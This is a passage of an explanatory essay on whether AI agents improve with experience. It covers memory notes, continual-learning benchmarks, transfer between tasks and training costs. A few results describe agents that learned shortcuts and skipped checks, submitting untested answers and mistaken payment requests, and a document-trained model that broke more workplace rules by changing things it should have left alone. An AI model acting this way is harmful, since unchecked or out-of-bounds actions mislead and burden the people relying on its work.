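Another of their results shows that much of the benefit is recall. As the notes on a set of school mathematics problems grew from 1,001 to 1,904 entries, accuracy rose from 81.2 to 94.2 percent on the practice problems, but only from 81.3 to 83.3 percent on new ones. Cai and colleagues present both gains as evidence that performance grows predictably with experience, though the gain on new problems was less than a sixth as large.

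In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) looked at which kinds of notes a new agent needs. They sorted the lessons from six projects into facts about the field, rules drawn from failures, templates for methods that had worked, and an order in which to study the cases. An agent that inherited all four succeeded in every test on the same six kinds of task, with an average score of 4.0. On two diagnostic tasks, leaving out the facts reduced the score to 3.0, and leaving out any one of the others reduced it to between 3.2 and 3.4. An agent given a plain list of rules instead scored 2.9. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that the notes would help on other tasks, but the comparison suggests that an office should record facts and methods as well as mistakes.

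Inherited notes can also do damage. Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which a model scored lower with another model's notes than with none, because the notes mixed the other model's habits with knowledge of the task. In another study they cite, repeatedly compressing a model's context lost 60 percent of the facts and dropped some rules of behaviour without warning. An office that lets its copies rewrite a shared file every night would need to check that the important rules are still there.

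### Learning the saxophone from notes

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill at all. He imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played one either. However good the notes become, each student is still a beginner. A copy with fixed weights is in a similar position. It can read that the committee dislikes tall buildings, but the notes won't contain an experienced planner's tacit sense that a scheme is in trouble.

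Supporters of notes reply that what a model lacks in a particular workplace is mostly information, such as who approves a drainage plan and where to find old decisions, and notes can hold that. Improvements in general ability come from the next model, which arrives a few months later and can use, correct and shorten the existing notes. If the office reserves 500,000 tokens of a million-token window for notes and adds 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. Longer documents can stay on disk until a copy needs them.

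On this view, notes have been disappointing so far because models write them badly. The writer has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy doesn't, and predict how that copy will interpret a short sentence without seeing the surrounding work. An untested proposal is for developers to train models to do this. After a task, one copy would write notes, and fresh copies would use them on the same task, on similar tasks and on unrelated ones. Training would reward good scores on these tasks and penalise long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach copies to ignore advice that doesn't apply.

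This approach also captures little tacit knowledge. Epoch AI concedes that a written summary loses much of how a person performs a task, and suggests that a model could store such knowledge in a specially trained cache instead of as text. The model could prepare this cache during idle hours by reviewing its recent work. Its weights would stay fixed, but people could no longer read the lessons or easily correct them.

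The experiments support the reply for lessons that fit into a rule, such as which annuity formula to use, but they support Patel where the work calls for practised judgement. In the contest that Fallah and colleagues set up, for example, training the model's weights worked far better than keeping earlier examples in the context window.

Still, a language model is rarely as new to a task as Patel's students are to the saxophone. It's more like a clarinettist learning the saxophone, who would get a lot out of a page on fingering. Written notes are useful to a model in the same way from the first day, and the developer can later train the lesson into the weights by giving the notes to the teacher in self-distillation.

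## Do current agents get better at a job with practice?

A useful note can improve a copy's work from the first day, but an experienced worker keeps getting better for months. In 2026 several research groups tested whether AI agents also keep improving, by giving them long series of related tasks and letting them keep their experience. The agents improved mainly where they could reuse facts about their surroundings. They gained little where the lesson was harder to extract, and experience sometimes made them worse.

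### Separating learning from ability

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. A high score doesn't prove it either, because a capable agent may do well without using its experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running the same agent on the same tasks in two ways. In one run it keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the other it starts every task with an empty memory. The difference is the gain:

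gain = score with experience − score without experience

An easy task is easy in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out. To compare different kinds of work, the researchers divide by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose the committee accepts 40 percent of a planning model's reports when the model starts each one with an empty memory, and 55 percent when the model can use its earlier cases. The model has gained 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, so its normalised gain is 25 percent. The tasks must also share something that the agent can discover but could not have read during training, such as the odd column names in one company's database.

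Other groups use variations on this comparison. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents attempt five series of 100 subtasks both in sequence and independently. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents attempt 100 advanced tasks with and without earlier practice on two related basic tasks. AgentCL, which Shu and colleagues published in June, uses controlled series of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL tests both memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

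Without such a comparison, repeated tries can look like learning. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), an agent that operates a phone completed 50.0 percent of single-app tasks on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within three attempts. An agent with no memory and a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt would complete 87.5 percent within three attempts by luck alone. Luck usually adds less than that because real tasks differ in difficulty. Most of the agents without long-term memory hardly improved after their first attempt, so memory probably helped, but the rise in completed tasks doesn't show how much.

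### Six kinds of work

Continual Learning Bench has six tasks, each of which gives the agent 12 to 120 cases in one setting. The agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database, maps the radio channels in use, fixes bugs in two programs, estimates survival rates for an invented disease, plays poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasts sales for a furniture retailer. Two or three experts reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

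The best of the twelve systems tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record of its earlier cases in the context window. The table gives its average score per case, calculated from the published totals. The poker scores are in big blinds; a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.

| Task | Cases | Without experience | With experience | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
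| Sales forecasts | 12 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Radio channels | 90 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease survival | 20 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |

The normalised gains average 25.4 percent. Those in poker and the disease task are small enough to be chance.

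The sales task shows the clearest learning curve. Each year the agent sees one shop's sales for the past year and forecasts demand for 75 combinations of product, city and year. Without experience, its errors add up to 57 percent of total sales. With experience, its score had risen by the third forecast and then stayed high, so it learned nearly all it would learn in the first two rounds. If those two forecasts were no better than the average forecast without experience, the errors in the other ten must have averaged about 8 percent.

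Much of this improvement probably comes from keeping data. The retailer's system deletes old sales figures, but an agent with a memory can save them and fit one forecasting program to data from several years and shops. A clerk who kept the old spreadsheets would improve for the same reason. In the database task, the agent with experience did better largely because the agent without it often scored zero. The agent with experience avoided those zeros but didn't improve steadily.

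Asawa and colleagues take an average gain of 25.4 percent as a sign that agents still learn poorly. That is somewhat too harsh, because no learner could reach the maximum. For full marks in the database task, an agent would have to answer every question correctly, including the first, without running any queries. In the radio task, it would have to list all 13 channels from the first scan, although most are almost silent for the first 30 scans.

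The gain depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole record produced a gain of 20.1 percent, and Mem0, a program that retrieves the ten most relevant memories at each step, produced 20.2 percent. The gain was only 7.8 percent when the model kept its own notepad. ACE's playbook produced 8.6 percent and cost more than three times as much to run as keeping the whole record. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the simplest method beats dedicated memory systems, though Mem0 did about as well. The result also depends on the series being short, because a record of several years' work would be far too long for the context window.

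### Five assignments in a row

In *Continual Learning Exam*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave agents longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments, covering 89 occupations. In one task, an engineer's company uses an old processor design. The agent first finds which later bug fixes affect it, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter. It then adapts and tests the fixes, prepares the design for security approval and writes a notice for customers.

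An agent must pass each assignment to receive the next, and it passes only if its work meets every item on a checklist. The checklists average 19 items for first assignments and 37 for fifth assignments. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agent could keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of the 600 assignments when it could submit each only once. In a second run, an agent that failed an assignment was told which category of requirement it had missed and could submit once more. Opus 5 then passed 47.7 percent and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0 to 40.2 percent. Across the 17 combinations of model and agent software, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points.

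These improvements combine the effects of the hint and the second chance, and they don't measure what the agent learned from earlier tasks. Zhao and colleagues note that measuring this would take a matched run in which the agent's memory is reset to its initial state before every task. Even then, the agent would still have access to some of its earlier work, because files from one assignment stay in place for the next.

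Another pattern in the results looks like learning but may not be. In the first run, the median agent passed the second assignment in 50 percent of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 75 percent of the tasks where it had passed the fourth. But an agent reaches the fifth assignment mostly in tasks that suit it. For example, an agent might have a 90 percent chance of passing any assignment in half the tasks and a 10 percent chance in the other half. Without learning anything, it would pass 50 percent of the first assignments and 82 percent of the second assignments it reached, because most of the hard tasks would have dropped out.

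The agent software made a large difference. In the second run, six models passed an average of 28.2 percent of the assignments with a program called Hermes-Agent and 16.8 percent with another called OpenClaw. The gap may be partly due to Hermes-Agent making better use of past experience, but it may also handle individual tasks better.

### Learning in context or in the weights

All of these agents learned without changing their weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) compared that approach with training. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, in four settings with 21 to 44 tasks each: fixing bugs in one program, handling files in a set of simulated apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to a financial database.

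In each round, 16 copies of the model attempted the same task, with the same weights and past attempts in their context windows. The researchers scored only the first round on each task, before the model had learned anything from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. They ran each series of tasks in five different orders. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Of the four context methods they tried, it shows the one with the best average, which kept successful attempts until the context window was full.

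| Method | Bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

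Putting past attempts in the agent's context raised the success rate by about 21 points, compared with eight for reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context method raised the average by two points, which is close to the margin of error. But it improved the average for all four context methods, by as much as 6.3 points, so the benefit is probably real. On the app tasks, keeping failed attempts as well as successful ones lowered the success rate from 78.2 to 62.6 percent.

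In Fallah and colleagues' contest, by contrast, training the weights worked better than using the context window. The tasks may explain the difference. A past attempt to fix a bug shows where code is located in the program, and the next copy can use that directly. In the contest, a record of the opponent's last attack was less useful because the next attack could be different. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite another study, WHALE, which found that whether it is better to change the agent's software or the model's weights depends on the field.

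An earlier paper, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, July 2026), compared prompt-based, imitation-based and reinforcement learning methods under the same conditions. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, the methods updated between stages on curated data, and none combined training with keeping past attempts in the context window. This is more like a company retraining its model from time to time than an agent learning from every case.

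### How experience can make an agent worse

In the November experiments, the model learned shortcuts from past attempts. It looked up less code and fewer app instructions and finished in fewer steps, usually because it had already learned where to find things. But it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it.

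One app task was to split a $119 electricity bill among four people, which comes to $29.75 each. In one attempt, the model with past attempts in its context asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. With reinforcement learning added, the model calculated the right share, read back its three requests and succeeded. All 16 attempts succeeded with reinforcement learning, compared with ten using context alone. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning corrects habits that the model picks up from the examples but that aren't rewarded in the current task. A self-distillation teacher also works from examples in its context, so it may pass on the same habits.

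Agents also hold on to beliefs after conditions change. Halfway through the database task in Continual Learning Bench, the company adds a column of new prices but leaves the old column in place, so a query that used to work still runs but returns the wrong answer. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Similarly, a planning model could keep writing for councillors after they had lost their seats in an election.

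In the sales task, an agent made the opposite mistake by giving too much weight to its latest result and too little to what it already knew about the New York market. After one forecast, it decided that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames there, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next forecast, it decided that it had underestimated demand, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Its score, which covered all 75 predictions, had only fallen from 0.945 to 0.936.

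Keeping notes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse at poker. It won 2.64 big blinds a hand with no memory of earlier hands but only 0.96 with a notepad. The opponents changed several times during the series, so notes about one could easily have misled the agent about the next, though the totals don't prove this. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates the problem in a 12-round series of code repairs by keeping the lessons the same and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. A skill that helped with its own kind of repair could lower overall performance when the agent retrieved it for every kind.

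An agent may also fail to use a lesson that does fit. The disease task has five studies, each of which records different facts about its patients. In one run, the agent reached a study that didn't record family history or several other facts it had seen in earlier studies. It decided the patient groups defined by those facts didn't apply, and submitted the same three survival rates for 28 of the 36 groups. It scored 0.005, almost the same as it would have by giving every group the study's average.

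Asawa and colleagues measured how well agents carry knowledge across a change in conditions by separating the gain on the first case after each change from the gain on the cases that follow. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on those first cases with either the whole record or ACE. Its improvement came from repeated practice under the same conditions, and some of it disappeared at each change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but adapted less well to new information.

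### Newer models and human learners

A newer model could start with a higher score without learning any faster. Zhao and colleagues tested three generations of Google's Gemini Flash with the same agent software. The table gives the percentage of assignments passed.

| Model | One submission | Hint and second submission | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
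| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.2 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

The newest model started only 0.2 points higher than the oldest but gained much more from the hint and second chance. This may mean newer models make better use of feedback, but each figure comes from a single run. Correcting a piece of work after a hint also isn't the same as doing the next piece better.

Newer or more expensive models did not consistently learn more on Continual Learning Bench, which measures learning separately from ability. With the whole record in context, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 percent, while the older, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent, while Sonnet 4.6, which came out two months earlier, gained 25.4 percent. These models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

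Neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks, and neither did Mirtaheri and colleagues. Experts judged whether the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were learnable, but didn't work through the series themselves. We therefore don't know how many sales forecasts a person would need to make to reach the agent's level, or how many of the 120 professional tasks an experienced employee would complete under the same rules.

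### Months of work and many copies

These tests measure how many rounds an agent needs, but they leave out most of the waiting that the real job would involve. In the sales task, an agent moves on to the next year as soon as it submits its forecast. A real retailer would wait a year to see how accurate the forecast was, so two rounds of learning would take two years. Claude Code with Opus 5 got through all 120 professional tasks, including the second submissions, in 59 hours of working time because it never had to wait for a customer or a regulator.

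The tests also favour lessons that are easy to detect. Asawa and colleagues told their reviewers to avoid tasks in which improvement would be too subtle or noisy to learn within the series. This makes the tests cleaner but excludes work such as persuading a planning committee, where a better report may change only a few votes a year. Most of the series also contain only tens of cases, so they can't show whether an agent is still improving after six months or has filled its memory with outdated advice.

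The professional exam includes simulated email and chat, and some assignments depend on preferences that a user expressed earlier. But every expected result had to be written down in advance. A checklist can require a letter to include a traffic count, but it can't easily cover an office's unwritten rules about whom to consult first. The agent also has no colleagues who notice its mistakes over several months and gradually trust it with harder cases.

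Both benchmarks test one agent working through one series of tasks, so they don't measure the main advantage copies are supposed to have. The November study comes closer to measuring it. When at least one of the 16 copies solves a task, the context method adds one successful attempt to the shared record if there is room, and all the copies can use it on the next task. But the study always used 16 copies on the same task, so its results don't show whether 1,000 copies working on different cases would need fewer rounds. Combee merges notes from many attempts at once, but its tests didn't follow the copies through a long series in which conditions changed.

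## Does each job have to be learned separately?

A model that has learned one job may have to start again on the next. Suppose the planning office's model took ten rounds to learn its work. If it needed another ten for the licensing desk and ten more for planning in another city, learning every job in the economy would take an enormous amount of practice. Each new job would need only a little more practice if most of the model's skill carried over. Researchers have measured this carry-over, called transfer, between puzzles, office tasks and programming.

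### One occupation at a time

In Wyclif's Dust, Hugh-Jones argues that the early progress of language models gave a misleading picture of how AI learns. Developers trained models on a huge mass of text, and the models became fairly good at many things at once, because people have written about both plumbing and actuarial science. Practice has no common format like text. A plumber learns from joints that leak and an actuary from claims that exceed her estimates, so reinforcement learning needs different tasks and scoring for each job.

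Tacit knowledge makes the problem harder because nobody knows how much of it carries over. Hugh-Jones asks whether a good lawyer's tacit skills would help a model become a good doctor, and whether a trader's would still work at a hedge fund with a different approach. His town planners in Leeds and Bristol are the closest case because they share an occupation and national law. People spend years specialising and don't easily transfer skills between fields, so he thinks we should probably expect the same of AI.

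Greater intelligence would not remove the difficulty. A brilliant person who changes jobs still has a lot to learn, and she can't work out by reasoning alone what the highways engineers want if nobody has written it down. A company could therefore build an AI that reasons and learns as well as a person and still be a long way from one that can do every job as well as a person. Hugh-Jones calls the first "cognitive AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and the second "economic AGI".

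People, however, specialise partly because life is too short to learn ten professions. A company with many copies of an AI doesn't have that limit, because some copies could learn law while others learn medicine. Even if every occupation needed its own practice, a company with enough computers and practice tasks could teach its copies a thousand occupations in the time it takes to learn the slowest one.

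### The case for a general learner

AI companies are betting on the opposite view, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They train models on many checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping the models will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite mistakes and ambiguity. A model with those skills could pick up a new job within a session, as a capable temporary worker does, and the wastefulness of its original training would then matter little.

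Patel takes the companies' spending as a sign that they don't fully believe models will soon learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says they pay suppliers for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't practice every program they might need before they start work, and he argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job too. He accepts that teaching a common skill like browsing once is more efficient than having every user's copy learn it, but he thinks most jobs also require many skills particular to one company. The spending is weak evidence, because a company that expected a better learner in two years would still want to sell a model that can use Excel today.

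The research organisation Forethought distinguishes between the tasks a trained system can do and the tasks its learning method can be used for. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games. Each job may therefore need its own practice even if one learning method works for all of them. Forethought expects future AI systems to invent a method that needs no more examples than a person does, but acknowledges that what models learn from reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only to a limited extent.

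### How far practice carries over

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in one environment improves performance in others. They used two small models and five environments: a shopping site, questions that require a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a simple grid world. In each of ten training runs, one model practiced in one environment and was then tested in all five. On average, practice raised the score by 46 points in the environment where it took place and by 3.4 points in the others. Practice in one environment sometimes lowered the score in another, as when the larger model practiced in the grid world and its score on the shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3 percent.

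Transfer was strong within one environment. When the larger model practised only the easy shopping tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 percent. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer between environments to differences in the background knowledge an agent needs, what it sees and the actions it can take. They also found that a model could train in one environment after another and forget little, so a single model could accumulate skills even if it had to learn each one separately.

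Larger models that practise more realistic work show more transfer. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks, such as deciding which software subscriptions to renew. None involved programming, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real programs, rose by 5.8 points. After this training, the model reread less, made shorter changes to the code, and ran a formal test in nearly twice as many attempts.

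Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the office tasks taught four habits that any long job needs: choosing the right next goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, remembering the overall requirements while working on a detail, and checking the result. For example, a planner who spends all day on a scheme's parking and misses the deadline for its flood survey has forgotten the overall requirements. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't separate the effect of the tasks' structure from the effects of their other features.

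In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) compared transfer with direct practice. They trained one version of a model to answer questions about PDF documents and another to use the email, calendar and other services of a simulated company. They then tested both on AutomationBench, a set of office tasks in six departments.

| Change on AutomationBench (percentage points) | Practice on documents | Practice on office services |
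|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +8.0 | +12.7 |
| Tasks with at least one broken rule | +5.3 | −4.8 |

Practice on documents produced nearly two thirds of the gain in completed tasks, but the model also broke more rules. One likely reason is that a model scored zero or less on the company tasks if it changed something it should have left alone, while the document questions had no such penalty. The version trained on the company's services also checked the inbox or the messaging system more often before it acted. In a planning office, the version trained on documents might write a good letter and send it to someone who wasn't supposed to see it.

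Other results from the same study show that a skill can depend heavily on the tools available. Practice at reading charts raised a model's score by 11.2 points when it could run code and enlarge parts of the image, but by only 0.2 points when it couldn't. Programming practice added 6.3 points on a test of command-line work when the model used familiar agent software. With different software, it added 1.6 points, a gain small enough to be chance. Both this study and the one on office work come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and benefits if they appear to teach general skills. However, the company also published the near-zero results.

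### Which skills transfer, and in which direction

Transfer between subjects can be large on short problems, but it depends on the pair of subjects. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at algorithmic puzzles raised a small model's score by 29.1 points in algebra and 22.3 in geometry. Practice at games also helped with algebra, although the model remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the accuracy a trained model is statistically guaranteed to reach, which is lower than its measured score. Practice in mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy in every other subject tested, while practice at writing database queries lowered it by four points in mathematics.

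The direction of transfer matters for office work because much of it has no single right answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared practice on problems with checkable answers and practice on open-ended requests, where a second model scored the quality of the answers. Open-ended practice improved mathematics and programming almost as much as practice in mathematics did, but practice with checkable answers improved open-ended writing only up to a point. The models were small and gave single answers, so the pattern may not hold for long tasks. If it does, a model trained only on what a program can check will fall short in jobs that depend on judgement.

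Variety also helps. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones of four kinds. The smaller but more varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set taught. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models became better at using unfamiliar tools as the number of practice environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The last increase helped less, which the paper takes as a sign of diminishing returns, but it added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the previous increase. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers need environments with different rules, because more tasks under the same rules teach a model only to cope with those rules.

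### From short tasks to long ones

A job also requires keeping a piece of work going for days or months, but most practice tasks are much shorter. After Amodei remarks on models that train on short contexts and then run on long ones, Patel asks more broadly how a lot of office exercises could prepare a model to build a business if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare it for long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

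*h1* (2025) joined existing short problems into chains, rewarded a model only for the final result, and lengthened the chains as training went on. The model became much better at long problems, including types it hadn't practised. This method solves a shortage of long tasks, but it doesn't show that short practice is enough, because the model still practised on long problems. The office tasks that helped with programming were long too. In one that Ritchie and colleagues mapped in detail, the agent pursued 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep.

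A chain of puzzles also stays the same while the model works on it. During a six-month planning case, the developer may change the design, a neighbour may hire a lawyer, and the officer who promised a concession may leave. Practice on chained puzzles can teach a model to keep track of its own work, but not how to respond when other people change the situation.

### Practising for one particular task

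If general training leaves gaps, a developer can wait until a task arrives and then train the model for it. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning on the Job: Test-Time Curricula for Targeted Reinforcement Learning*. The model receives the target tasks and selects 1,000 related practice problems from a collection of about 265,000. It goes through them twice, trying each problem 16 times per pass, for 32,000 attempts in all. Training updates the model's weights after every eight problems, which makes 250 rounds. At five minutes a round, that would take about 21 hours.

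For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on 1,000 problems chosen at random from the collection. The table gives the scores of a model with 8 billion weights. The average covers seven tests in mathematics, programming and science.

| Practice | 2025 mathematics competition | Programming contests (CodeElo) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 13.7 | 31.3 |
| Random problems | 38.3 | 22.7 | 42.2 |
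| Problems chosen for the test | 41.7 | 29.3 | 46.6 |

Practice on random problems produced about 70 percent of the average gain from targeted practice. Much of what the model needed to learn was therefore general. The rest of the gain was specific to the test, and this part was largest in programming contests. A smaller but newer model gained less from targeting, and on two of the seven tests it did slightly better with random problems.

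Training on a narrower set of problems sometimes improved results further. Training a separate version of the model for each of the 30 competition questions worked better than training one version for the whole competition. But separate versions for biology, physics and chemistry did about as well as one for all three. The specialised models also did badly on tests unrelated to their practice, so a company that used this method for many jobs might need a different version for each.

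Part of any gain may come from learning how to present an answer. If a program can't find the answer in a response, it marks the response wrong however good the reasoning was. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues allow for this with a lower limit on the real improvement:

real improvement ≥ score after training − (score before training / share of readable answers before training)

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are readable before training, and training raises its score from 30 to 55 percent. Half of its readable answers were right at the start. If its reasoning was no more reliable in the unreadable answers, it may have been right in up to half of all cases, so only five of the 25 points gained are certain to come from better reasoning. By this measure, the 8-billion-weight model still improved substantially. Transfer results need the same caution because practice in any subject can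 teach a model the expected format, which is why the scores in *REASONING GYM* rose sharply at the start of training.

The method also needs a collection that contains suitable practice problems. Mathematics and programming have hundreds of thousands of problems from which to pick the thousand most useful, but nobody has a comparable collection of negotiations with highways engineers.

### What the million-fold comparison counts

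Patel's claim that people learn about a million times as much from each example as models do during training seems to rest on a comparison in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions:

20 trillion / 200 million = 100,000

200 trillion / 200 million = 1,000,000

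A million is therefore near the top of the range. More importantly, the comparison counts all the language a person and a model have ever taken in, not their attempts at a job.

The gap shrinks if the count includes what people see and feel. Patel puts that at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would leave a gap of around a thousandfold. But he argues that the extra input can't explain the gap, because people who are blind or deaf take in far less and are just as intelligent. He doesn't think evolution explains it either, because the human genome is about three gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes.

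He also rejects the idea that larger models would close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law gives a model's prediction error as

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For an infinitely large model, the middle term would be zero, so the model could reach the same error with less data. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it would need about 8.5 times less data than a model with the best balance of size and data. That is close to Patel's figure of ten and far below even a thousand.

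None of this measures how fast a trained model learns something new within a session. Training has to teach the network even what words and objects are, which a new employee learned as a child. A trained model already has this knowledge in its weights, and it can often use an unfamiliar program after reading the instructions once. People depend on prior knowledge too. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, keys and monsters in a simple video game, and the time people needed to finish it rose from under two minutes to more than 20.

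The useful comparison for a job is therefore between an educated person and a trained model. Patel thinks models still do badly in that comparison. He argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model each skill and have it attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model as a customer-support agent for an imaginary seller of computer parts. It made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and the share of new tasks it completed rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent. A new employee who handled 20 cases a day and became fully productive in the eight weeks that the Mellon study found for clerical workers would have seen 800 cases by then. The model made 20 times as many attempts and still failed nearly two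 thirds of the new tasks. The tasks were difficult, since the model had to meet every requirement on an expert's list, and the employee might have failed many of them too. Still, this rough estimate suggests that the model needs tens or perhaps hundreds of times as much practice as a person, which is far less than a million times as much.

Parallel copies can make up for needing far more data than a person. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress* argues that even if AI systems needed a thousand times as much data, tens of thousands of copies could collect it and learn the job sooner. Working at human speed, 10,000 copies would collect that data in a tenth of the time the person takes to gain her experience. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. What the model learned from its 16,000 customer-support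 attempts also carried over a little, adding 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use and customer service.

### Spreading the cost over copies

Since copying the weights costs almost nothing, the cost of learning for each post that the model fills is

cost per copy = number of attempts × cost per attempt / number of copies

If learning a job takes a million attempts at $1 each, it costs $1 million. That is $100 per copy if 10,000 copies do the job, but more than $333,000 per copy if there are only three posts. The table shows how the cost changes when the job needs fewer attempts.

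| Attempts needed, at $1 each | 10,000 copies | 300 copies | 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $3,333 | $333,333 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $33 | $3,333 |
| 100 | $0.01 | $0.33 | $33 |

Patel uses the same reasoning to explain why AI companies can afford such inefficient training. Nobody would educate a person who had to read every public program before writing one, because she could then work on only one project at a time. But a trained model can run billions of sessions and apply its training in each one.

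An employer could compare these costs with what a Swiss firm spends on bringing a skilled recruit up to speed, which is about twelve weeks' pay, or $14,400 at $1,200 a week. If a skill takes a million attempts to learn, training the model costs less than this per post once the employer has 70 posts. With only three posts, the model would have to learn the role in about 43,000 attempts. This comparison leaves out the wages the employer would save and the new practice it might have to pay for whenever the rules changed.

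For a small role, finding enough attempts is often harder than paying for them. Three planners who each handle 20 cases a day see 15,000 a year, so a million real cases would take them 67 years. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, a model would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. If only one person holds the role, four months of recording would produce only four months of experience, and the model would have to learn by watching that person, as an apprentice does.

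### Common occupations and firm-specific roles

Most jobs combine tasks that are common to many workplaces with tasks that are specific to one. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be to build a practice environment for each task within an occupation, rather than for the occupation as a whole. Practice on a task that many occupations share, such as reconciling two spreadsheets, helps an AI system learn all of them. A company could teach an AI system a common occupation largely through such tasks and spread the cost over thousands of positions, provided it can make the practice repeatable.

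*FinProBench* (2026) suggests that the written record leaves out more about specialised roles than about others. It compared checklists for judging professional work drawn up from the task description alone with checklists drawn up from real work products. In 30 roles whose kinds of document are widely available online, the description-based checklists covered 89.2 percent of the professional standards, and those based on real work covered 90.7 percent. In 27 more specialised roles, the figures were 78.0 and 99.1 percent. A model needs these standards to practise towards, although having them doesn't guarantee that it can do the work.

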